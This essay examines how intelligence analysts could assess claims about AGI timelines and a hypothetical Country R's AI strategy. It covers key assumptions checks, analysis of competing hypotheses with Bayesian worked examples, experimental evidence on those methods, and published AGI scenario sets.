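In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Communist Party then uses them for repression, cyberattacks and military power. Anthropic wants policymakers to act this year.

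Anthropic gives several reasons for expecting transformative AI so soon. Performance improves predictably with more computing power and data, and AI increasingly speeds up the development of new AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, also helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. These are good reasons to expect fast progress, but none of them establishes a date. Scaling laws predict performance, but not how much performance makes a system transformative. Anthropic gives no probability for 2028. It does see a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as America's breakaway opportunity, but that is a claim about the contest with China.

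Many of Anthropic's claims about China would hold even if transformative AI were decades away. For example, it cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also describes smuggled servers and Chinese companies that train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

The urgency of Anthropic's recommendations depends on its assumed arrival date for advanced AI. Even in the first scenario, China has capabilities like those of the best American models of 2028 by 2029 or 2030, so the recommended policies delay it by only a year or two. That delay matters a great deal if those years settle the military balance, but much less if AI takes decades to change it. Anthropic varies American policy between its two scenarios but keeps the arrival date fixed, so it doesn't show how useful the recommendations would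 be if that date is wrong.

Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it wants to restrain. That is a reason to examine its premises, though it doesn't show that any of them is false.

### Ding's seven assumptions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, did much of this examination about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He attributes seven assumptions to the company:

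1. Transformative AI arrives in two years, so only actions within that window will decide the competition.
2. Its capabilities will spread almost immediately.
3. If Chinese models come close to American ones, China will win at putting them to use.
4. There are only two scenarios.
5. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos, the Communist Party would have had first access to it.
6. Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation.
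7. A close race discourages responsible development.

The third, fifth and sixth assumptions are about China. Ding disputes the third with ordinary evidence, such as Chinese businesses using cloud computing at half the American rate. He sees some validity in the fifth, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a laboratory to tell the government first. He gives the most space to the first and second, which are about AI in general.

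On the first, Ding recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that such AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ding says he has heard that AGI is two years away ever since he began working on AI governance in 2017. This is a fair reason to distrust confident dates. But the two forecasts may not conflict, since a system that arrives in 2027 will "have arrived" by 2028. Past forecasts that came too early are also weak evidence about what laboratories can build now. A commenter on the essay similarly complained that Ding hardly takes seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time.

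His case against the second assumption is stronger. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic's source was a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine. He studied the history of more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding makes his own assumption, that AI will spread as electricity did, though he acknowledges that self-improving AI might not. As evidence that it will still spread slowly, he cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. That was a small team at an early stage, so the experiment can't settle how fast an army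 would adapt.

The dispute shows that "AGI by 2028" can hide two premises, one about when the technology exists and one about when it changes the balance of power. Ding's alternative of ten years or more concerns the second. He and Anthropic could both be right if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and took until 2040 to reshape armies. The question about Country R is only whether R will have the system, so a policymaker who reads the answer as a warning has added a premise about the system's effects.

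Ding explains why the dates matter for policy. If AI takes a decade or more to have a major effect, the benefits of export controls shrink and their drawbacks grow, because China has time to build its own chip industry and chip companies can reorganize their supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. Anthropic had already considered the first drawback in its paper. It sees little evidence that China's chip program will challenge American leadership, and notes that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. That answer is reasonable for 2028 but much less reassuring for 2040, so even their disagreement over Chinese chip factories depends partly on when AI will matter.

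### The premises of the case for racing

Anthropic says that "race" is a misleading word because the competition has no finish line. Other Americans do call for a race, and the commission's crash program is one example that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss. These two philosophers identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should hurry to build AGI before its competitors:

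1. AGI, or some other very powerful AI, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. The country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Someone else is racing, or probably will.

A conventional intelligence agency could gather evidence on the fourth. In its recommendation, the commission did not establish the first or the fourth.

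Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Only the order of these scores matters, and that order depends heavily on the second assumption, because a country that races alone dominates its rival and a country that holds back alone is dominated. Without the first assumption, the countries have no reason to play the game yet.

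The philosophers at first grant all four assumptions and still oppose racing, because haste raises the risk of losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war. They later question the second and fourth assumptions, but they never need to deny that AGI is feasible soon. An analyst who is certain that it is feasible could therefore accept their conclusion, and could expect a rival's leaders to find it persuasive too. This is another reason not to infer from AGI's feasibility that a rival is racing to build it.

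They also describe an idea that supports two of the assumptions at once. In an "intelligence explosion", AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. Anyone who expects this will think both that AGI is near and that the first country to build it will pull far ahead. On a checklist, these look like independent premises. Suppose an analyst gives each a 50% chance. If they were independent, the chance that both hold would be 25%, but if both depended entirely on an intelligence explosion, it would be 50%. Anthropic's paper also relies on AI that does AI research, both for its expectation of rapid progress and for its claim that more computing power compounds into a durable lead.

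### Where the check can fail

People who share an assumption may never write it down. The CIA lists seven strategic assumptions that went unchallenged, among them that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that China would not cross the Yalu River in 1950, and that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs in 2003. All seven are about what governments or peoples would do, could do or were doing, not about whether a technology could exist. Analysts who learn the check from such examples will scrutinize their beliefs about R's leaders, but may overlook a belief about AI that everyone in the office holds.

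Outsiders help only if they think differently about AGI, and a panel drawn entirely from AI companies might not. The CIA's contrarian techniques require analysts to argue from different views. In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best possible case against a strongly held view, and in a Team B exercise, two teams analyze the same problem from opposing assumptions. If an agency assigned A's view of feasibility to one team and B's to another, it would produce the two papers on Country R on purpose and know why they differed.

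A finished list also contains no probabilities. "Such a system is reachable by the end of 2030" appears in A's list whether A believes it at 55% or at 95%. With R's chance fixed at 60%, A's "roughly even chance" holds only while the feasibility prior is between 75% and about 92%. If A's prior fell to 70%, the estimate would be 42%, which is "unlikely". B's "very unlikely" holds for any prior from about 8% to 33%. So a modest change of mind about AI would change A's wording but might not change B's. Labels such as "supported" and "uncertain" don't show this sensitivity. The Defense Intelligence Agency teaches subjective probability as a separate technique, and an analyst would need something like it here.

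The check can also become a formality if an office adds "we assume that AGI is technically achievable" to every paper and never thinks about it again. The fourth step is the best protection, since an analyst who can't say what would lower the 80% has not really examined the assumption. Very long lists are another danger because a linchpin can easily get lost in them. *Key Assumptions Check* reports a trial in which Scott Roberts had a language model look for assumptions in a report on North Korean IT workers. The model found about 30, of "varying quality", and often missed evidence for an assumption elsewhere in the report because it read the text in pieces. The trial was informal and covered only one document, with no human analysts for comparison.

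*Key Assumptions Check* reports the sniper case and Roberts's trial but cites no controlled comparison. Neither example can show whether analysts who run the check judge better than analysts who don't.

Researchers could test the check on AGI claims fairly easily. They could give two groups of analysts the same file on Country R and have only one group run the check. Readers who saw only the finished papers would then guess how likely each writer thought it was that anyone could build AGI by the end of 2030. If the check works, their guesses should be more accurate for the group that ran it.

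## Does analysis of competing hypotheses separate the evidence from the analyst's belief?

A key assumptions check examines only an analyst's premises, while analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compares each piece of evidence with every explanation the analysts can think of. Heuer developed ACH because he thought analysts usually settle on the answer that looks most likely, find plenty of evidence for it and stop, without noticing that most of this evidence fits other answers just as well. An analyst who takes every chip shipment as evidence of an AGI program is making this mistake, so ACH looks like a promising remedy.

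### The eight steps and the scoring rule

Heuer's procedure is as follows:

1. Identify the possible hypotheses, using a group of analysts with different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
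4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses, not to prove them.
6. Ask how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, not only the likeliest.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

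In the fifth step, the analyst ranks the hypotheses by their minuses, and the one with the fewest is probably the most likely. Pluses count for little, because anyone can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Heuer calls this ranking rough because some evidence matters more, and he uses a double minus for a very strong argument against a hypothesis.

Software makes the rule stricter. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes a widely used program from the Palo Alto Research Center. In the paper's version of its scoring, a hypothesis loses four points for a "very inconsistent" rating on reliable and relevant evidence and two for an "inconsistent" one, while consistent evidence adds no points.

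The most important idea in the procedure is diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer uses the medical example of a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little help in identifying the illness. His invented example for analysts asks whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he would not retaliate is worthless as evidence, because he might say so whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are diagnostic, because they are more probable if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

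### A matrix for Country R

Suppose analysts want to know what Country R is trying to do with AI. They consider four hypotheses: an all-out state bid for AGI, private laboratories seeking AGI without a state program, a diffusion strategy, and a concealed program. They have five items of evidence, each of a different kind. In the matrix, a plus means the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, a minus means it is inconsistent, and a zero means it is irrelevant.

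| Evidence on R | State bid | Private laboratories | Diffusion strategy | Concealed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches call AI a national priority | + | + | + | + |
| R is building one very large computing cluster | + | + | − − | − |
| R's best laboratories release their models openly | − | + | + | 0 |
| Laboratories are recruiting specialists in automating AI research | + | + | − | + |
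| Most state spending on AI goes to factories and hospitals | − | + | + | 0 |
| **Minuses** | **2** | **0** | **3** | **1** |

The speeches have no diagnostic value, because a government would call AI a priority under any of the four hypotheses, so the fourth step would delete them. A speech would be diagnostic only if it contained something that a government with a diffusion strategy would be unlikely to say, so the meaning of the Politburo's ambiguous phrase matters in the Chinese case.

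The cluster is the most diagnostic item because training a leading model takes a great many chips in one place, while spreading existing AI through an economy mostly takes smaller data centers near the users. The other three rows are weaker evidence. For example, a government racing for a decisive lead would probably keep its best models to itself, but it might let companies publish them until the race became serious. Two analysts could therefore reasonably mark the open releases differently, and every other mark in the matrix also depends on the analyst's judgment.

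The private laboratories hypothesis ranks first, with no minuses. An analyst who had asked only whether R was racing for AGI or pursuing a diffusion strategy would have missed it, so the first step was useful.

The concealed program ranks second, for a worse reason. Secrecy explains missing evidence, so the hypothesis predicts little that is observable and gets few minuses. Heuer wants analysts to keep such hypotheses until evidence disproves them. He argues that with ACH, the analysts who failed to predict India's nuclear tests would have considered that India was planning to test and hiding the preparations. Although he wrote this after the tests, his advice is sensible, but ranking hypotheses by minuses alone will favor whichever one is hardest to check. Whether a concealed AGI program in R is plausible depends partly on whether anyone there would think AGI worth hiding, and the matrix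 doesn't yet include that question.

### Two conclusions from one matrix

Analysts A and B agree about R's leaders. Suppose that two colleagues, C and D, disagree about them because both mirror-image. C thinks AGI is close and assumes that R's leaders think so too. D thinks it is remote and assumes the same of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, they compare only the state bid and the diffusion strategy. Before they open the file on R, C's prior odds on a state bid are 1 to 1 and D's are 1 to 9.

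They then agree completely about the evidence. Heuer suggests that analysts who want more precision than pluses and minuses can ask how probable each item would be if the hypothesis were true. C and D both give these answers:

| Evidence | If state bid | If diffusion strategy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| Large cluster | 60% | 15% | 4 to 1 |
| Open releases | 30% | 60% | 1 to 2 |
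| Recruitment | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 |
| State spending | 40% | 80% | 1 to 2 |

If the items are independent of each other under each hypothesis, their ratios multiply: 1 × 4 × ½ × 2 × ½ = 2. Taken together, the evidence is twice as probable if R is making a state bid. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio of the evidence

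C's odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. D's become 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Using ICD 203's terms, C would call a state bid "likely" and D would call it "very unlikely", although their matrices are identical. For D to reach 67%, the evidence would have to favor the state bid by 18 to 1.

Heuer says the matrix can highlight precisely where analysts disagree. It can't do that here, because C and D differ only in what they believed before they began. The scoring rule doesn't show the difference either. It ranks the state bid, with two minuses, above the diffusion strategy, with three, for both analysts, even though D thinks the diffusion strategy is more than four times as likely as the state bid.

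### Adding the feasibility belief as a row

Heuer says that an analyst who disagrees with the matrix has left out some factor and should add it. In the second step of the method, he already has analysts list their own assumptions as evidence, because these often drive the final judgment.

So C adds the row "AI that can do most AI research is reachable by the end of 2030", and D adds a row for the claim that it isn't. Each assumes that R's leaders share the belief when scoring the row.

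| | State bid | Private laboratories | Diffusion strategy | Concealed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuses from the evidence | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C's row: reachable | + | + | − − | + |
| **C's total** | **2** | **0** | **5** | **1** |
| D's row: not reachable | − − | − | + | − − |
| **D's total** | **4** | **1** | **3** | **3** |

In the sixth step, the analyst considers what would happen if a critical item were wrong. Private laboratories rank first with C's row, with D's row and with neither, so their position doesn't depend on feasibility. Feasibility does affect the order of the other two hypotheses that C and D were comparing, because the state bid ranks above the diffusion strategy with C's row and below it with D's. Heuer would have both analysts say this in their reports, so that a reader could see that their dispute about R's strategy comes from a dispute about AI.

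Scoring the row also exposes the mirror imaging. C has to explain why AGI being near counts against a diffusion strategy, and her only reason is that she assumes R's leaders see what she sees. But leaders who doubted AGI, or couldn't get the chips, might well choose diffusion even if AGI were close. The row should therefore read "R's leaders believe that AGI is reachable by the end of 2030". Spies and speeches can provide evidence about that, while C's and D's own opinions of the technology are irrelevant to it.

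A and B, however, agree about R's leaders and do not mirror-image, so a belief about feasibility is irrelevant to all four hypotheses. They would mark the row zero throughout and delete it in the fourth step. Heuer asks analysts to keep deleted items on a separate list, but a policymaker is unlikely to see it. The matrix would look sound even though it omitted the belief that accounts for the difference between 48% and 6%.

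The cure is to change the columns. A and B were asked whether R will have the system by the end of 2030, and that question has three possible answers:

| | Nobody can build it by then | It can be built, but R doesn't have it | R has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| B | 90% | 4% | 6% |

Feasibility now has its own column, but the evidence on R hardly bears on it. R would build clusters and recruit specialists whether or not the system it wanted was possible. Only rows about the progress of AI research could separate the first column from the other two. An analyst who filled in this matrix would see that the agency's file on R contained almost nothing about the largest disagreement. But none of the eight steps requires these columns, so someone has to realize first that feasibility is in doubt.

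### Stating prior beliefs and evidence separately

A Bayesian estimate always includes a prior. In an example from Karvetski and Mandel, an investigator must decide whether a graffiti suspect is a street artist or a gang member. A background check makes her 75% sure that he is a street artist. An informant of unknown reliability, whom she expects to be right 55% of the time, also says he is a street artist, and her probability rises to 79%. Then an informant she trusts to be right 95% of the time says he is a gang member, and her probability that he is a street artist falls to 16%. A colleague who disputes the 75% can replace it and keep her estimates of the informants' reliability. C and D could do the same with their prior odds.

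CIA analysts tried Bayesian estimates around 1970. In the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, Jack Zlotnick described the method and Charles Fisk compared it with conventional estimates of the danger of war between China and the Soviet Union. Both wrote before Heuer's articles on analysis, which date from 1978 to 1986, so neither could compare the method with ACH.

Agencies today sometimes use only part of Bayesian reasoning. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, the British defense intelligence manual tells analysts to ask how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, as Bayesian reasoning requires. But analysts then turn the answers into scores from 0 to 4 and add them up, without asking how likely the hypothesis was before considering the evidence.

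Bayesian estimates have weaknesses too. The calculations can be complex, and analysts may need software for them. C and D's percentages are guesses, but the arithmetic can make them look like measurements. Analysts also have to avoid counting overlapping evidence twice. If R is recruiting specialists only to staff the new cluster, the recruitment row and the cluster row are evidence of the same decision. Without the recruitment row, the evidence favors neither hypothesis, and C and D are back at 50% and 10%. This error is also easy to make with ACH. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

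### What happened when analysts used ACH

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organization, who had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day ACH course and told them to use the technique. The other half could work as they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also knew which of 12 characteristics the man had, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, and how common each one was in every tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% probability that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

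The man's characteristics raised the probability that he was Acanda from 5% to 8% and the probability that he was Conda from 30% to 46%, a factor of about one and a half in each case. The evidence therefore favored the two tribes about equally, and almost all of the difference between 8% and 46% came from their population shares. Analysts had to use these shares as prior probabilities, usually called base rates, to reach the right answer by sound reasoning.

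Only 12% of the analysts using ACH took the base rates into account, compared with 52% of the others. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and one would expect it because the procedure gives no guidance on base rates. Yet ACH made little difference to whether analysts chose the right tribe. In the ACH group, 36% did, compared with 33% in the other group.

The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, so with 25 people in each group the experiment gives only weak evidence that ACH made their estimates worse, and no evidence that it made them better.

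Other results favored ACH. Of the analysts who used it, 80% considered how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with 32% of the others, and 60% checked how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions, compared with 4%. Their ratings of the usefulness of the 12 characteristics also correlated more strongly with the true values (0.68 against 0.17). ACH did teach people to recognize diagnostic evidence, but they didn't use that knowledge to produce better probabilities.

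Part of the reason may be that the analysts didn't follow the procedure. Only 5 of the 25 chose their tribe by counting only the evidence against each one, as Heuer prescribes, while 19 also counted the evidence for each. The experiment therefore arguably tested ACH as analysts use it, not as Heuer designed it. But the 19 may have had good reason to count favorable evidence, since ignoring it throws information away. Nine of the 25 also reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could trace reached conclusions that matched it. If C and D behaved like the nine, they could fill in a matrix and then write down what they had believed all along.

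In another study, 161 students and staff at a British university evaluated the same evidence as text, in a matrix like Heuer's, or in a matrix with the hypotheses down the side. Only the last group was significantly less likely to choose the answer that people reach by counting supporting evidence alone. Putting the hypotheses down the side might therefore be an easy way to improve ACH.

In the other, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets solved similar problems without being told to use ACH. About two-thirds weighed evidence both for and against, 19% counted only the evidence for, and 15% only the evidence against. When the researchers then changed how credible the evidence was, nearly all of the first group adjusted their choice, but only a third of the last group did, though that group had only nine people. The results suggest that analysts are less prone to seek only confirming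 evidence than Heuer feared, at least on a subject about which they have no opinions.

### Tests outside the agencies

Karvetski and Mandel wanted a task closer to real intelligence work, with vague and unreliable evidence. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees online and randomly assigned them to use ACH or no particular technique. Each participant judged six graffiti cases like the one above, with a background check that used words such as "likely" and two informants graded on NATO's scale for sources. Because the evidence was too vague for there to be a correct answer, the researchers checked whether each participant's answers were consistent with each other and with what the participant had said the words and grades meant.

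ACH helped on none of these checks. In both groups, the probabilities people gave the two hypotheses added up to well over 100%, and people changed their minds less than their own figures implied they should. The six cases included three pairs that differed only in which hypothesis the evidence favored. A person's answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a small, borderline gap.

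In the ACH group, a report that a participant judged no more reliable than a coin toss still counted in favor of whatever it claimed, with about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable report. If a source nobody could assess reported a secret AGI program in R, analysts might give the rumor the same undeserved weight.

The same paper summarizes two other experiments. In one, mock analysts' probabilities were less coherent after they used ACH than before, and the average of their estimates was less accurate. The analysts were no more accurate than a control group. In the other, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (favoring evidence that supports what one already thinks) nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The summary gives no figures for Whitesmith's experiment, so it is hard to say how much weight the result deserves.

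ACH has done well in some tests. Air Force sergeant Robert Folker compared it with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found that it offered a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Dhami and colleagues cite a 2008 study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among those with no analytic experience but not among experienced analysts, partly because the experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with. ACH may therefore help new staff more than the senior specialists who write assessments of AI, though a study of 24 people is too small to settle that.

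The broadest judgment comes from *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), published in *Intelligence & National Security*. It covers seven articles on six experiments and finds that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgment and may even harm it, though parts of it might help. It advises agencies not to require ACH training or use. David Mandel, a Canadian defense scientist, co-wrote the review and helped run several of the experiments, including the tribes and graffiti experiments. His involvement doesn't discredit the results, but a test by researchers with no position on the technique would be valuable.

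### Replies from defenders, and what worked better

Heuer wrote that no procedure could guarantee a correct answer, since the result still depends on fallible judgment of incomplete information. He did claim that ACH guarantees an appropriate process, improves the odds of being right and leaves a record that others can check. The experiments don't support the claim about better odds. The claim about the record is more defensible, because a matrix shows how an analyst read each item, but C's and D's matrices would not show why they disagreed.

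Another defense is that the experiments are too artificial. Real analysts have to find their hypotheses and evidence, and ACH is supposed to help with both. In the experiment with the tribes, the researchers supplied the four hypotheses and nearly everyone in both groups listed them all, so ACH's first step could not help. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on an ambiguous one. That seems right about weighing evidence, but it doesn't address whether ACH helps analysts find hypotheses. In the case of R, the search for hypotheses produced the winning explanation.

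In May 2026 an article in The Cipher Brief argued that the analysis of competing hypotheses was both more important and more achievable now that AI was spreading. The article did not test this claim. Software could propose more hypotheses and fill in the matrix's cells faster, but the matrix would still lack a prior.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, rejects the basis of the technique. It argues that Heuer reduced analysis to psychology, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. The objection fits AGI well, because A and B may both have reasoned carefully from the technical literature and still disagree about feasibility. In that case there is no mental error for a technique to correct, and the two need to argue about AI.

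Simple arithmetic improved the 50 British analysts' accuracy more than ACH did. When the researchers adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. When they also averaged the answers of all 50, it fell to 9. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts brought much of the gain. Some of the improvement came only from smoothing out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers.

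Training in Bayesian reasoning has helped too. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they themselves had given the higher probability, compared with 83% after brief training.

None of this would settle the disagreement about Country R, because A's and B's probabilities already add up to 100%. The average of their headline estimates is 27%, or "unlikely", which may well be a better forecast than either. But a policymaker who saw only the 27% wouldn't learn that one analyst thought the system was probably reachable and the other thought it almost certainly wasn't. If an agency averages, it should average each part of the estimate and publish the results, which here are a 45% probability that the system is reachable and a 60% probability that R has it if so.

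### From tribes to AGI

We can infer little about AGI assessments from the size of the errors in these experiments. The analysts in the tribes experiment had reliable evidence and exact population shares, but no one can look up the share of technologies like AGI that arrive on time. The analysts also had no stake in whether the prisoner was Conda, whereas people who work on AI often have a strong view of AGI, and sometimes a career built on it.

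The kind of error may differ as well. In the laboratory, analysts ignored a prior probability printed on the page. With AGI, they are more likely to rely on a prior that nobody has written down. ACH could fail in either case because its scoring rule doesn't include a prior, and that would be true however the 50 trainees had behaved.

The experiments also mostly tested people working alone, while Heuer recommends a group with different perspectives for the first step. There is little evidence on groups. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which nine teams of three students used a shared version of ACH. Every group in the study showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger where members had started with similar beliefs. The study did not include teams working without ACH and was too small for statistical tests. Still, an office in which everyone expects AGI soon, or nobody does, would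 resemble the teams with the stronger bias.

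## What do alternative futures add when experts disagree about AGI?

Analysis of competing hypotheses ends with a ranking, and analysts who disagree about AGI may produce the same ranking for different reasons. Analysts who use alternative futures instead describe a small set of contrasting worlds without ranking them, treat each as possible and work out what it would mean for the policymaker. The CIA's 2009 primer recommends the technique for situations too complex or uncertain for a single forecast.

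### The procedure

The steps are roughly these:

1. Agree on the question, usually after interviewing experts.
2. List the forces that could change the answer.
3. Choose the two that are most important and most uncertain, and give each two contrasting endpoints.
4. Cross them to make a grid of four cells.
5. Write a short story for each cell, including how the world got there.
6. Name signposts that would show which future is arriving.

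The third step determines whether a belief about AGI is exposed. People choose axes they consider uncertain, so a group that unanimously expects AGI soon won't choose it as one. If the experts disagree about AGI, someone will probably propose it as an axis.

### Four futures for Country R

For Country R, one axis is whether AGI is reachable soon (by the end of 2030) or late. As before, the proxy for AGI is a system that can do most AI research work. The other axis is whether R makes a bid for AGI or follows a diffusion strategy.

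| | R bids for AGI | R follows a diffusion strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable soon** | **Contest.** In R: chips go into one or two giant clusters, the best laboratories stop releasing their models, and they hire specialists in automating AI research. Worldwide: AI completes longer and longer research tasks without help. | **Late start.** In R: chips go to many small data centers, state money goes to factories and hospitals, and laboratories release their models openly. Worldwide: AI completes longer and longer research tasks without help. |
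| **Reachable late** | **Expensive miss.** In R: the same as in the contest. Worldwide: larger training runs bring smaller and smaller gains. | **Slow spread.** In R: the same as in the late start. Worldwide: larger training runs bring smaller and smaller gains. |

The two cells in each column look the same to anyone watching R. If satellite photographs showed that R had doubled its cluster, analysts would have more reason to think R was bidding for AGI, but the photographs would fit the contest and the expensive miss equally well. Analysts who collect more intelligence on R can therefore learn which column they are in, but hardly ever which row.

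R's own research results are a partial exception, since a breakthrough there would be evidence about which row is correct. A report of a disappointing training run would be weaker evidence, because poor chips or poor engineering could explain it just as well as a limit on the technology could. The other evidence for distinguishing the rows comes from the leading laboratories, wherever they are, and much of it is public.

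Analysts A and B could agree on every word of this grid, but A would give the top row a probability of 80% and B would give it 10%. Their headline estimates both refer to the contest, the only cell in which R could have the system. Like their lists of assumptions, the grid would show a policymaker that they disagree about AI, not about R.

### Does feasibility vary in published scenarios?

Published sets of AI futures differ in whether they let feasibility vary. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) keep it fixed in the eight futures of *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, which RAND published in July 2025. They define AGI as AI capable of any intellectual task that humans can perform, and they assume that it is possible and will be transformative. Their futures vary in whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and in whether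 AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because its development is halted. The United States leads alone in "The New '90s", for example, and China does in "Authoritarian Advantage".

AGI fails to arrive in only two of the eight futures. In "The Corked Bottle" the cause is a judgment that the risk is too great, and in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" it is a war. B expects laboratories to still be trying and failing to build AGI in 2030, but none of the eight futures describes that outcome.

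Pavel and colleagues chose their futures for their potential impact rather than their likelihood. They tested drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, then revised them. They acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over. Their second axis is an outcome, not a cause, so the grid sorts possible endings without explaining what would lead to each. The lists of assumptions that accompany the stories provide that explanation. One assumption in the story where a coalition of democracies comes out ahead is that technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage. The researchers say this is unclear, because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits.

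Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, do let feasibility vary. Their work grew out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the government's Privy Council Office. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The background paper set out five possible courses for AI up to 2030:

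- Stall: AI is barely more capable than today.
- Plateau: AI improves, then slows short of AGI.
- Fast: AI is still short of AGI but heading towards it.
- Accelerating: AI has reached AGI.
- Exponential: AI has become superintelligent.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined these with two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). From the resulting 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, they selected five scenarios. One is a stall, which they consider unlikely. In another, "Precarious Precipice", advanced AI is approaching AGI. The other three have superintelligence by 2030.

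They gave the plateau no scenario of its own because people living through one could not be confident that a breakthrough wasn't about to end it. Analysts watching R have the same difficulty with the rows of their grid. But this decision leaves out a slowdown short of AGI, which many skeptics would consider the most likely future. They also skipped AGI itself because they expected many copies of it running at high speed to soon produce superintelligence. Someone who accepted that AGI was near could still reject that further assumption about feasibility.

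Other scenario sets include futures that AGI skeptics expect. Before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government published five scenarios for 2030, one of them called "AI Disappoints". The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a "Plateau" scenario in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. RAND itself varies feasibility in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study of economic growth that compares a world of AI agents that work at least as well as people with a "Tool World" of specialized systems that never become general.

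The set of futures closest to the grid for Country R comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is meant to bring out the hidden assumptions in confident policy arguments. They ask whether AI will progress towards superintelligence or hit limits for an extended period, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Combining the two possible answers to each question gives eight worlds.

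In a world where superintelligence is reachable, catching up is hard and China is racing, they think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If the first two conditions hold but China is not racing, they think such a mobilization would probably be unnecessary. If superintelligence is out of reach but catching up is hard and China is racing, they favor spending on research, though not at emergency levels. The US-China commission's call for a crash program thus fits the first of these worlds much better than the other two.

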